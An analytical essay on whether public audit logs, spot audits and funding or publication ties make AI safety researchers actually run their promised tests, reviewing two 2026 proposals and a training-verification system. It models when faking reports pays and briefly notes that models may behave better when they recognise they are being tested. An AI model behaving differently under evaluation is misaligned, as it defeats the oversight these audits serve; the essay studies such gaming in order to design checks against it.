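# Public audit logs and incentives for AI safety compliance: do disclosure and funding ties change what researchers do?

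## How disclosure and money could change what researchers do

A public audit log is a dated public record of commitments, artefacts and results that outsiders can check. In AI safety, researchers would post their safety promises before training a model, saved copies of the model during training, and then the results of the tests they had promised to run. Some people would make funding or publication conditional on this, so a team that fails to post would lose its grant or its place at a conference. Medicine, environmental regulation and internet security have all tried similar rules. People subject to those rules have sometimes changed their practices, but in other cases they have changed only what they file.

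Suppose five researchers at a university hold a $500,000 grant to train a language model and study how reliably it refuses to help with cyberattacks. Before training starts, their funder wants them to publish a safety contract, a written commitment that states the limits they will keep, the tests they will run and what they will do if the model fails one. (The term has no settled definition.) During training they must post checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's parameters. Each comes with a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes, so anyone who later obtains the checkpoint can tell whether the team altered it. At the end they must post their validation results, the outcomes of the tests they named in advance as evidence that the model is safe. If they don't, the funder keeps the rest of the money.

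Naming the tests beforehand is borrowed from preregistration, in which scientists publish a study's plan and outcome measures before they know the results. It stops a team from running twenty tests and reporting only the four that went well, but it does not by itself make anyone run a test.

A rule can change what researchers do only if several conditions hold. It has to create a record, and the record has to look different when the work behind it is bad. Somebody has to read the record and be able to respond in a way the team would mind. A graduate student who spots a missing test but has nobody to tell cannot do that. The team also has to expect all this early, while it is deciding whether to bother with a tedious evaluation, because a penalty that comes after the project ends cannot change how that project was done. If any of these conditions fails and researchers keep filing anyway, the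 result is hollow compliance, in which they meet the form of the rule without the conduct its makers wanted.

### Disclosure, publication ties and funding ties

If disclosure is the only measure, the consequences depend on who happens to read what is disclosed. Rivals may gloat, journalists may write a story, and a good doctoral candidate may go elsewhere. This can hurt a team with a reputation to lose and requires very little from the rule-maker, but no one is responsible for reading the disclosures.

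A publication tie makes acceptance by a journal or conference depend on compliance. In principle, this gives editors and reviewers power to enforce compliance. But they see the paper after the team has trained the model, when they can still demand a missing document but it is too late to stop a training run. The team can also submit the paper somewhere else.

A funding tie makes a grant, or its next payment, depend on compliance, and it can take effect while the work is still going on. If our team gets its money in four instalments, the funder can look at the log before each one. Funding ties put little pressure on frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, because these companies don't depend on research grants and can publish on their own websites. Funders may also be reluctant to withhold money, since a programme officer who cuts off a grant has to explain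 a failed project to her own board.

### When cheating pays

Whether a threat of this kind works depends partly on expected gains and losses. Economists still start from the model in Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), in which a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds that of spending the same time and resources on something else. The model explains offending by differences in what people stand to gain and lose, so offenders need not have unusual motives. According to FindLaw's summary, raising either the probability or the severity of punishment can turn the expected utility of an offence from positive to negative.

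In the model, our team can run the promised tests honestly, skip them, or fake the report. Running the tests costs $40,000 in computing and staff time, while faking the report costs $5,000 because plausible numbers take some effort to invent. The funder runs spot audits, which are checks of randomly chosen projects after they have reported. Proposals from 2026 for AI safety research also include such audits. An audit catches skipped tests 80% of the time and a faked report 20% of the time, and a team that is caught loses the whole $500,000. We assume for now that the team cares only about money and is indifferent to risk.

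If *p* is the chance of an audit, skipping costs an average of *p* × 0.8 × $500,000, or *p* × $400,000. Faking costs an average of $5,000 + *p* × 0.2 × $500,000, or $5,000 + *p* × $100,000.

| Audit rate | Honest testing | Skipping the tests | Faking the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| 1% | $40,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| 5% | $40,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 10% | $40,000 | $40,000 | $15,000 |
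| 20% | $40,000 | $80,000 | $25,000 |
| 35% | $40,000 | $140,000 | $40,000 |
| 50% | $40,000 | $200,000 | $55,000 |

Above an audit rate of 10%, researchers no longer gain by skipping reports, but until the rate reaches 35%, they still do better by faking reports than by running the tests. Between those two rates, the log can be full even though nobody runs a test, so a funder who judged the scheme by counting missing reports might well be pleased with it.

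Once the audit rate reaches about 1.7%, a team that is willing to lie does better by faking than by skipping, so the 10% threshold does not affect its choice. That threshold matters to a team that would cut a corner but would not invent data. There are probably many such teams, which is one reason to expect weak audits to do some good.

The audit rate needed to make honesty the cheapest option is (*H* − *F*) / (*d* × *G*), where *H* is the cost of honest testing, *F* the cost of faking, *d* the chance that an audit detects a fake and *G* the grant. Doubling *d* from 20% to 40% halves the necessary rate, to 17.5%. Making fakes more expensive also lowers it. If the team has to post hashed checkpoints that a stranger could use to rerun the tests, a convincing fake might cost $30,000 instead of $5,000, and an audit rate of 10% would then be enough. This seems to me the best argument for the technical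 half of the proposals, because a log can make faking more expensive even in years when few people read it.

Under the same formula and costs, honesty is not the cheapest option for grants under $175,000, even if every project is audited. Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly condemn 5% of the honest teams they examine, honest work becomes riskier, and the necessary audit rate rises from 35% to about 47%.

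In the formula, a severe penalty can substitute for frequent audits, because the chance of detection is multiplied by the size of the loss. Becker noted, though, that people with judicial experience commonly held that changing the probability of conviction matters more than changing the punishment, and that no prominent theory explained why. In grant-making, one explanation is that a penalty doesn't deter researchers if they don't believe it will be enforced, however large it is, and they may doubt any funder would take back half a million dollars over a missing evaluation.

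Audits also cost money, and Becker's larger question was how much enforcement is worth buying, or "how many offenses should be permitted". A funder with a hundred grants like this one would have to audit 35 of them. If each audit cost $20,000, the total would be $700,000 out of $50 million, which seems inexpensive. The audits would be worth less if the tests themselves are poor evidence of safety, which this calculation doesn't address.

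### Effort moves to what the log records

The discussion so far has treated testing as a single task that a team does or doesn't do. But safety work has many parts, and a log captures some of them much better than others. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out what happens to the parts that are captured poorly.

In their model a principal (for us, the funder) employs an agent (the team) who divides effort among several tasks. The principal cannot see effort directly, only noisy signals of it, and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to the signals. One of their examples is bonus pay for teachers whose pupils do well in exams. Basic skills show up in the scores. Curiosity and creative thinking, let us assume, do not. The best bonus rate for the measured task is then

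α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the principal of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how fast each task becomes more burdensome as the agent does more of it. The denominator accounts for risk, so the bonus should be smaller when the agent dislikes risk (*r*) and when the signal is noisy (σ₁²). C₁₂ measures how effort on one task affects the burden of the other. If the two tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive, and the subtraction in the numerator lowers the bonus, possibly to zero or below. If doing one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should go up.

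Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved that in some cases the best linear contract contains no bonus, even if the worker is indifferent to risk. Suppose a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether he finishes on time but not his attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. Suppose too that the contractor doesn't mind working up to a point, so he will do that much for a flat fee and divide his effort as the homeowner prefers. If the homeowner adds any bonus for finishing on time, the contractor will put all his effort into that and neglect the details, making the job worthless.

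In our team's case, the safety contract names a set of 400 dangerous prompts and a refusal rate to reach. It doesn't cover the afternoon a doctoral student would have spent investigating a strange answer to a prompt outside the set, because nobody could have known about that answer in advance. If $500,000 depends on the 400 prompts, that investigation might not happen, even though the team hasn't cheated and every line in the log is true.

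How much this should worry a funder depends on the sign of C₁₂, which reflects whether logged and unlogged work help each other or compete. That is an empirical question. Building the software to run 400 prompts may make it easy to run 4,000 more, in which case they help each other. Close to a deadline they more likely compete. The no-bonus result also assumes that the named tests are worth nothing without the student's afternoon, which is extreme, since they are presumably worth something on their own. Under weaker assumptions, the stakes on the measured part should be lower when the unmeasured part matters more and competes with it.

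In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer does best to group easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and hard-to-measure tasks into another with weak incentives. A funder could similarly pay a separate group to run the contracted tests and leave the researchers free to explore.

### Measures under pressure

In the multitask model, the signal keeps its meaning, since more effort at basic skills still raises the score. Two other well-known warnings concern the signal itself.

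The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about British monetary policy in the 1970s, when central banks tried to guide policy by statistical relationships between the money supply and the rest of the economy, and those relationships broke down. In his own account, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he conceded that the oil shock, the inflation and the property boom of 1973–74 would have weakened them anyway. But he found it remarkable that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that the authorities had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked as a throwaway joke that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control.

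Goodhart was describing correlations, which can disappear without anybody lying. The familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase that obscures this. Suppose that today only careful labs bother to publish long, detailed validation results. A funder notices this and makes such results a condition of every grant. Every applicant then supplies them, and the funder can no longer use length and detail to identify the careful labs.

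Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, proposed a harsher law in the same decade. He held that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. American police forces under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved, could corrupt the number by not recording complaints until they had solved them. More seriously, they could distort justice itself by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to a pile of unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. In a schooling experiment in Texarkana, private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the children the answers to particular items on the final test.

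Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but one of his anecdotes bears directly on audit logs. In Chicago, people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote count was protected by elaborate precautions and the census by few. Campbell explained that votes had always decided who got jobs and money, while until recently hardly anyone had used census figures for political purposes. By the same reasoning, a study that finds today's voluntary safety results honest gives little assurance that they will stay honest once grants depend on them. Campbell also noticed that an outside evaluator caught the contractors in Texarkana, and he wanted more outside evaluation of that kind.

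### Fines as prices

Most researchers who test their models do so because they think they ought to or want to know the answer, not because of an audit. Such motives would also discourage cheating. In the worked example, if faking a report would trouble the team's members as much as losing $25,000, the audit rate needed to keep them honest drops from 35% to 10%. The worry about paying or fining people is that the money may remove these motives.

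The best-known evidence for this comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, between January and June 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents came late. The parents' contract did not mention a penalty. For the first four weeks, the researchers only recorded how often parents were late. Then six of the centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parents came more than ten minutes late. The other four went on as before. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept recording late arrivals for four more weeks.

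Before the fine, each of the six centres averaged about 8 late pick-ups a week. The average rose to about 16 while the fine was in force and to about 19 after it ended. In the four centres without a fine, the averages over the same periods were about 10, 9 and 8.

The fine was only 10 shekels, when parents paid 1,400 a month for each child, a parking ticket cost 75, and a babysitter earned 15 to 20 an hour. Gneezy and Rustichini did not think every fine would increase lateness, and they accepted that a large enough one would reduce it. They offered two main explanations and could not decide between them. The first is that parents had not known what would happen if they were late too often, and some may have feared that the centre would expel their child, until they learned from the fine that the worst penalty was 10 shekels. The second is that the fine changed the social norm, because parents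 stopped seeing the teacher's waiting as a kindness they should not abuse and began to see it as a service they could buy.

If the information story is right, a funder should avoid announcing a small penalty. If our team had feared losing its whole grant, it would learn that skipping the tests forfeits only $20,000, half of what the tests cost. A larger or vaguer penalty would fix that. If the norm story is right, a larger penalty may still work where auditors look, but the team has lost its scruples, and its conduct may get worse everywhere else. On either story, a funder who tries a small penalty and then withdraws it cannot count on the old behaviour returning.

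A second experiment in the same article by Gneezy and Rustichini gives the norm story some support. They paid people 60 shekels to take a 50-question IQ test. Those who were also promised a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those offered only the 60 shekels.

Ariel Rubinstein, an Israeli game theorist, did not believe that the day-care experiment could have run as described, and looked into it. In October 2005, Econlib quoted his findings that nobody had tried to check the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk with the teachers. In *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Nick Brown added that the number of children in each centre seems never to change over twenty weeks, and that the researchers had promised Rubinstein contact with the centres and then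 lost the list of names. A reader reasonably replied that the day-care article gives only one enrolment figure per centre, which may just be loose reporting.

*The Second Day-Care Center Study*, a short draft by Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), repeated the design in ten centres over 18 weeks, this time with records for each family and with managers who had agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Late pick-ups rose again in the six centres with the fine, and rose further after it ended. The increase was larger among families who had often been late before the fine, so the fine seems to have mainly affected parents who were already inclined to break the rule.

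In a later online survey, by contrast, people asked to imagine the day-care situation said that a fine would make them more punctual and that they would return to their old habits once it ended. But readers of *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* pointed out that imagining a fine is very different from paying one. I give more weight to the two field studies, which had control groups and found a large effect. Still, the same two researchers ran both studies, which included only twelve fined centres in total, and the fines were trivial. The studies show that a penalty can backfire, but they are weak evidence that a $500,000 penalty would.

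### Telling conduct from paperwork

The dispute over the day-care centres was about access to the people who had seen what happened, and any study of an audit log faces the same difficulty. Filings are the easiest thing to count. If 10% of teams posted validation results before a rule and 95% do afterwards, the rule probably led more teams to post results. But in the worked example, an audit rate of 20% would produce the same increase without any additional testing.

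Measuring conduct before and after is better, but other things change in the meantime. Without the four centres that had no fine, the rise in lateness could have been attributed to the season. A comparison group solves this problem if conduct in both groups would have changed in the same way without the scheme. That assumption is doubtful when teams choose whether to join, because careful teams join first. Assigning teams to the scheme at random removes this difficulty.

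However, if a trial of a funding tie uses the teams' own reports as its outcome, it can show only that the tie causes better reports, even if the trial is perfectly randomised. To learn about conduct, someone independent has to repeat the measurements, as researchers did with factory pollution in a randomised experiment on auditors in Gujarat, India. For our team, that would mean rerunning the 400 prompts on the hashed checkpoint. If the numbers match, the team's report was accurate.

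Even the rerun would not detect the doctoral student's lost afternoon. To detect that, an evaluator would have to try the model on dangerous prompts that the contract didn't name and the team had no reason to expect, then compare the results with those of models from teams under no such contract. It would also be worth returning after the funding tie ends, as the day-care researchers did after the fine was removed, to see whether the teams still run their tests.

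## Two 2026 proposals for AI safety research

In 2020, OpenAI and its co-authors published a report on how outsiders could check AI developers' claims. They wanted standard-setting bodies to develop audit trail requirements for safety-critical uses of AI, and governments to fund more academic computing power so that researchers outside industry could verify companies' claims. Two proposals from 2026 give much more detail on what a researcher would have to file and who would look at it. One is a code for all AI safety research, and the other is a set of rules for a single conference. Neither appears to be in force anywhere yet.

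### A code for the whole field

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety research needs stricter rules than other AI research because it tries to show that failures are absent. A team can show that its image classifier is better by reporting its accuracy, but a team that claims its model won't help anyone make a pathogen has to rule out failures, including those that appear only when somebody works hard to produce them. The model may also behave better when it is being tested. Safety researchers are mostly interested in the rare failures, such as the 0.1% of tests failed by a model that passes 99.9%.

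His answer, published in July, is the Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment, or ECAISA. It does not certify that a model is safe, since Navaie thinks no finite set of tests could do that for a general-purpose system. He aims for a research record that a stranger can inspect and contest. The code has eight principles:

1. Researchers preregister their hypotheses, and they release code, data, checkpoints and evaluation software before publication.
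2. They report every result, including failures, disclose funding and conflicts of interest, and keep tamper-evident logs of the project.
3. They claim no more than their evidence supports, and fix their analysis plan in advance.
4. For any major safety claim, they commission at least one independent team to try to break the result.
5. They maintain their data and models for other people's use, with version numbers, permanent identifiers and documentation.
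6. They publish the findings of a red team, a group that attacks the system on purpose, alongside the paper.
7. They keep a register of what they don't know and update it as evidence comes in.
8. They label speculation as speculation and say which decisions their results can support. (Navaie calls this "epistemic hygiene" in one place and "decision relevance" in another, and the two versions only partly overlap.)

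Scorers give a paper 0 on a principle if the practice is absent, 1 if it is partly there and 2 if the paper meets a stated threshold. They may use only the paper, its appendices and material the authors link to, and they choose the lower score when in doubt.

The rubric's summary and its full codebook set different thresholds for a 2 on independent verification. Under the summary, a team that merely invites outsiders to attack its result earns a 2 only if there is evidence that someone took up the invitation. Under the full codebook, a clearly defined protocol is enough, so a team could get full marks without anyone ever checking its result.

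The requirements increase with the stakes. For early conceptual work, researchers need only label their conjectures, disclose conflicts of interest and keep a short register of uncertainties. Empirical claims that guide other research also need a preregistration or analysis plan, full reporting and a replication package. Claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failure need outside verification and a red-team report as well. All eight principles apply to claims used to justify deploying a model or making policy, unless there is a documented exception for dangerous information.

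### Deciding what to keep secret

Some of this material should not be public. Anyone who downloads a checkpoint can retrain the model to stop refusing, and a list of prompts that get past a model's defences is useful to attackers. Navaie therefore offers a disclosure ladder with four levels:

- L0, public: the team releases its code, evaluation software, overall results and whatever data the law allows.
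- L1, public with redactions: the team removes dangerous prompts, model weights or attack details and logs its reasons.
- L2, controlled access: vetted replicators or red-teamers see the sensitive material under an agreement.
- L3, delayed release: the team announces now that the material exists and why it is secret, and releases it once the risk has fallen.

He compares this to the pharmaceutical industry, where companies keep their synthesis routes secret but publish trial protocols and data on side effects.

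A committee decides on each restriction. It includes at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an external expert in the subject. The members fill in a form that covers who could misuse the material and on what scale, how likely and harmful that would be, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, which level applies, and when to reconsider. An incomplete form is a reason to refuse the restriction. The members then sign a public log entry that gives the level, the kinds of material withheld and the date of the next review. Anyone can contest the decision, and a new committee then reviews it, with at least half its members new to the case. For deployment claims, a standing body that keeps minutes, much like a university ethics board, replaces the committee.

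The signatures should help, because they give particular people something to lose. But the lead researcher has a seat on the committee that decides whether her own evidence stays secret, and Navaie sets no voting rule. In companies, the internal safety team may replace the external expert for lower-stakes claims if the relevant knowledge is proprietary. Restricting evidence also carries very little penalty, since a paper that withholds most of its evidence still scores 2 for transparency if the paperwork is in order.

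### Seven mechanisms against gaming

Navaie expects people to game the code and calls the result "hollow compliance." He proposes seven mechanisms to make gaming it harder.

| Mechanism | Cheating it targets |
|---|---|
| Random spot audits of accepted papers and funded projects | Claiming code, data or checkpoints that don't exist or don't match the paper |
| A lottery that sends some high-stakes claims to outside verifiers | Steering verifiers towards the claims most likely to survive |
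| Signed releases with a list of file hashes | Swapping files after release, for instance just before an audit |
| A public issue tracker and a stated policy on corrections | Ignoring errors that other people have found |
| A public log of every restriction | Calling material dangerous because it is embarrassing |
| Minimum contents for red-team reports | Reporting a gentle attack in vague terms |
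| Disclosure of privileged access to models, computing power or test software | Presenting a result as easy to replicate when outsiders lack the means |

These measures differ in how hard they make faking. Navaie points out that a competent auditor would be suspicious of an uncertainty register that lists no failure modes, but a language model can write one with twenty plausible failure modes in a minute. A hostile replication is much harder to fake, because another team has to get the same result. Most of the deterrence would therefore have to come from the audits and the lottery.

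The lottery covers only the two highest tiers, so a lab that succeeds in labelling its safety claim as ordinary research never enters it. Navaie says the lottery stops labs from placing their strongest claims in a lower tier to avoid verification, but that would require someone to check the labels first.

Navaie asks conferences and funders to publish the aggregate outcomes of their spot audits, but he doesn't say what happens to a team that fails one. In the previous section's worked example, the team stood to lose $500,000 if an auditor caught it faking. If the only consequence is an anonymous entry in a table of statistics, a team gains by faking at any audit rate. A funder who adopted the code would need to add a penalty.

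He concedes that rich organisations may still produce convincing but empty records. For those cases he suggests drawing more deployment claims in the lottery, and he relies on outsiders to file public complaints.

### The first-mover problem

A lab that adopts the code alone pays for documentation and hostile replication while its rivals ship products. Navaie calls this a coordination failure. If every lab would comply as long as the others did, a credible joint announcement might solve it. If each lab would rather skip the work whatever its rivals do, someone has to change the payoffs, and all three of his routes to adoption are meant to do that.

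The first route is for conferences and journals to refuse high-stakes safety papers that lack a replication package, an adversarial verification report or an uncertainty register. The second is for funders to set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for teams that compete to refute prominent claims. The third is for regulators to write the requirements into codes of practice under the EU's AI Act, technical standards and procurement rules, so that compliance would help a company win contracts. Navaie would start with conferences and funders, because regulation is slow. He admits that none of this would remove the disadvantage for a lab that competes purely on capability.

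The 5–10% pays the checkers and takes nothing from a team that fails to comply, so it is not a funding tie. He separately suggests that funders could favour applicants who commit to the code. An undated forum post, *should ai safety funders require governance documentation*, comes closer to a tie. It proposes that funders make grantees document how they reach decisions, as clinical trials and nuclear facilities do, and argues that this has become practical because language models cut the work from hours to minutes. The same time savings also make the documents easier to fake.

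### What the evidence for the code shows

Navaie supports the code with two small studies. In the pilot, he alone scored ten alignment papers on five yes-or-no markers. Nine papers discussed their limitations substantively and four reported worst-case or adversarial tests, but only one passed the marker for transparency and only one passed the marker for complete reporting. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers that cite such checks reaches 27.8%, so he concludes that the practice cannot be common.

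The interval assumes a representative sample and accurate scoring, and the code's author did all the scoring alone. The marker also depends on what each paper cites, so it generally misses replications run after the paper came out. The pilot therefore suggests that safety researchers seldom arrange outside checks before they publish, a habit the code is meant to change. It provides little evidence about how often other teams check the results later. Navaie has registered a larger study of at least thirty papers with two scorers.

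The other study applied the rubric to eight influential papers, including OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. A second person scored three of them, which gave 24 pairs of scores. The two scorers agreed on 83% of the pairs, with a weighted kappa of 0.79. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. This suggests that two people can apply the rubric similarly, though three papers are very few and the scoring took place in-house.

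Every group of papers averaged zero on full reporting and on structured accounting for uncertainty. Navaie writes that independent verification also scored near zero, but his table gives averages of 0.75 for four papers on learning from human preferences and 1.00 for the papers on interpretability and robustness. A score of 1 means the authors checked their own work thoroughly without outside help, so the table still fits his broader point.

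Neither study tests whether papers that score higher are more often right. Navaie plans to compare matched papers on replication and error correction, and then have a conference, funder or lab adopt the code for one group of projects but not another. Until those tests are done, he says, people should treat the code as a well-specified proposal rather than a validated intervention.

### Reproducible safety claims at NeurIPS

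Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, computer scientists at Oxford, have a narrower focus in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (May 2026). NeurIPS is one of the main machine-learning conferences. The paper describes an "evidential inversion" in which the most important claims are the hardest to check. An ordinary image-recognition paper comes with code, model weights and a fixed test set, but a company reporting that a red team got no dangerous help with biological weapons from its model may offer only a few paragraphs of prose.

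Much of the two proposals' evidence concerns companies' own reports and transparency scores rather than NeurIPS papers. One of their main examples is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. Two outside institutes evaluated the model, but key parts of Anthropic's risk report remained redacted, and a rule for conference papers would not have changed that report.

The proposal covers claims that a highly capable general-purpose model is safe enough or that its risks are adequately controlled, if officials or buyers are likely to rely on those claims. A model counts as highly capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, or if the paper presents evidence of dangerous capabilities. Because authors could avoid the second condition by never claiming to have found such capabilities, Vishwarupe and colleagues also include every paper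 that reports a test for help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks, self-replication or strategic deception, whatever the result. A benchmark score alone is exempt unless the authors use it to argue, for example, that a model is ready for release.

Authors of such a paper would submit a claim inventory. For each claim they state its scope, the evidence a reader would need, how much of that evidence they will disclose and what remains uncertain. The scope statement says which version of the model they tested, in what environment and with which surrounding software. Then they choose a tier:

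- Public: the authors release the prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, and the claim gets full weight.
- Controlled: a confidential panel sees the sensitive evidence, while the public gets a summary and the reasons for secrecy. The claim counts as strong but qualified.
- Restricted: not even a panel can see the evidence, and the claim has to shrink.

A claim in the restricted tier may appear as background, but authors can't use it to say that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. A paper whose main empirical result depends on such a claim is unsuitable as an empirical safety paper at NeurIPS. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "right-scaling".

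This rule is the biggest difference from ECAISA. A team that keeps its evidence secret for convenience can't publish the claim it most wanted to make. The rule is also hard on honest teams whose evidence is too dangerous to share, since their conclusion may well be true. But readers have less reason to believe a conclusion when they can't see the evidence and don't know of anyone independent who has.

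The scheme would be phased in over three years. In the first year, authors answer five new checklist questions and ordinary reviewers read the inventories, which involve no secret material. In the second, a panel of five to seven people reviews at most five papers. Panel members must recuse themselves if they have written with the authors in the past five years, and they read the material on a secure system run by a partner such as a government AI safety institute. In the third year, papers carry a label (Publicly Reproducible, Confidentially Reviewed or Restricted Claim) and sanctions begin. Authors who justify their tier badly must revise. Those who refuse a change of tier get a weaker claim in the final review and a Restricted Claim label, and those who request controlled review in bad faith face rejection and referral to the senior organisers.

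All these sanctions concern the choice of tier, and none is specifically for inventing results. The panel gets instructions for accessing the checkpoint but is not required to rerun the tests.

Vishwarupe and colleagues answer five objections. One is that authors cannot release dangerous evidence. They reply that neither the controlled nor the restricted tier requires authors to release it, which seems right but incomplete.

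The NeurIPS proposal is less convincing on the objection that frontier AI companies don't need NeurIPS. It argues that companies submit important work there because peer review gives it legitimacy, and that the rule covers only claims for which authors want that legitimacy. This concedes that a company can publish the same claim on its own website without an inventory.

A related worry is that stricter rules would drive industry away. The proposal argues that companies already combine public reports with confidential review, and that readers learn something about a claim if a lab can't show its evidence even to a panel. But they would learn this only if the lab still submitted the paper, and nobody has data on how many labs would.

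Another objection is that a model in daily use runs into conditions that no fixed test reproduces. The reply is that scope statements do not remove this gap but let readers see where it is.

Finally, critics may fear that the panel will leak secrets or side with the companies. To address this, the proposal includes recusals, fixed terms and access logs. It acknowledges that few people are qualified and that some of them have ties to the labs. The five-year recusal rule shrinks the pool further.

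NeurIPS does not appear to have adopted the proposal. It did make the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, in which researchers retest published results, an official track this year, according to its announcement *MLRC 2026*. A careful study that fails to reproduce a result counts as a contribution. But the track is voluntary, begins after the original paper is out, and requires nothing of the original researchers. NeurIPS does not include the track's papers in its proceedings because they belong to the journal that first accepted them.

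### One claim under both schemes

Vishwarupe and colleagues include an invented submission that helps to compare the two schemes. In it, a team has trained a model called Frontier-7B to refuse requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team claims that on 2,400 internal prompts the model stays below the threshold for "medium uplift", a medium increase in what an attacker could do. If "7B" means seven billion parameters, the model is probably too small to reach the compute threshold, but the submission is in scope anyway because it reports a test for help with weapons.

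| | Navaie | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | The team publishes its hypothesis and analysis plan | No requirement |
| Public at publication | Code, safe data, red-team summary, uncertainty register, file hashes and a log entry for each restriction | Claim inventory, scope statement, summary of methods and results, reasons for secrecy and the panel's statement |
| Withheld | Dangerous prompts and attack details, and the checkpoint if the committee agrees | Prompts, scoring rules, score for each prompt, internal model logs and the checkpoint |
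| Who sees what is withheld | Vetted replicators or red-teamers | The confidential panel and the institute that hosts it |
| Who checks the claim | At least one hostile outside team, and perhaps a spot auditor | The panel, with ordinary reviewers for the rest of the paper |
| If no outsider may see the evidence | The claim can stand, with a logged exception | The claim becomes background |

In the invented case, the panel finds the claim adequately supported within its stated scope, with three caveats that do not appear in the label, Confidentially Reviewed. The team used another AI model to score the answers, and on a sample of 200 prompts that model disagreed with the majority of human judges about 8% of the time. If that rate held for all 2,400 prompts, roughly 190 scores would be in dispute, which could matter a great deal if the result was close to the threshold. The team also did not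 test the model with software that lets it act as an agent. Nor did it check whether the model behaved differently because it recognised the test.

The panel would also miss a team that wrote three sets of prompts and reported only the one on which the model did best, because the submission would look the same as if the team had written one set. Under ECAISA, the preregistered plan would name the set, which would expose the switch unless the team had tried all three before registering. However, the NeurIPS panel is better placed than Navaie's committee to reject a bad excuse for secrecy, because the lead researcher is not on the panel.

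### Plans, checkpoints and results in one record

Together, the first two principles of ECAISA would put plans, checkpoints and results on the public record, which seems to make it the closest published match to the log our team's funder wanted. Navaie does not use the term "safety contract", and ECAISA lacks one part of such a contract. Researchers have to say in advance what they expect and how they will analyse the results, but they don't have to promise to stop training, or do anything else, if the model fails.

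The word "contract" has other uses in this literature. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, use it for limits that software enforces on an AI agent while it works. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) describes "study contracts" for AI agents that carry out research. A person approves a study's specification, and any later change cancels the approval. Software then compares the planned runs with the actual runs and keeps failures in the total. This would make selective reporting harder, but an approved specification can still describe a poor study.

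Other researchers have built parts of the technical record without aiming at safety. In *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a training ledger links checkpoints to their scores on a validation set so that buyers and sellers can price training data. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the most complete system. A scientist tries out designs in private. When she wants one verified, she posts a blueprint of the whole training run to a ledger and then trains the model again under that blueprint. After each pass through the data, she posts a single hash covering all the checkpoints from that pass. A random draw, made only after she posts the hash, decides which short segments of training a second scientist will repeat. The ledger keeps every blueprint she posts and its verdict.

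If a share *s* of the segments is fake and the verifier repeats *k* segments, the chance of catching at least one fake is at least 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. With a tenth of the segments fake and twenty repeated, this minimum is about 88%. Nguyen and colleagues found that this spot check accounted for most of the detection. Their other test, which looks for odd statistics in the training record, did not distinguish honest runs from fabricated ones that replayed genuine statistics.

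In 2,700 training runs, the system wrongly rejected between 0 and 4.4% of the honest ones, depending on the type of model. The models had at most 500,000 parameters, and a seven-billion-parameter model would be at least 14,000 times as large. The system also verifies only the training, so our team could follow the blueprint exactly when training its model and still invent the answers to its 400 prompts.

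### Cost to small teams

Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that in the first year of the NeurIPS proposal, most authors would need minutes and those with safety claims might need several hours. Confidential review would take 40 to 60 hours per paper, shared among the panel.

ECAISA would cost much more, and Navaie gives no estimate. By default, a team commissions the hostile replication of its own major claims. If that cost $100,000, it would take up a fifth of our team's grant, while a large company could easily afford it. Navaie acknowledges that the code could entrench rich incumbents. He wants funders to pay for replication, shared test software and computing credits, and he wants conferences to help authors package their files.

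Whether his 5–10% would cover the checking depends on the type of check. The funder in the previous section, with a hundred grants of $500,000, would set aside $2.5 million to $5 million. At $20,000 each, that would buy 125 to 250 audits, more than one per grant. But Nguyen and colleagues found that verifying a training run cost 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as training the model again. If a run cost $100,000 and the same ratio held for large models, the money would cover verification of only 10 to 33 runs. A sensible funder would rerun the safety tests on the hashed checkpoint in most cases and repeat the training only when the claim depends on how the team trained the model.

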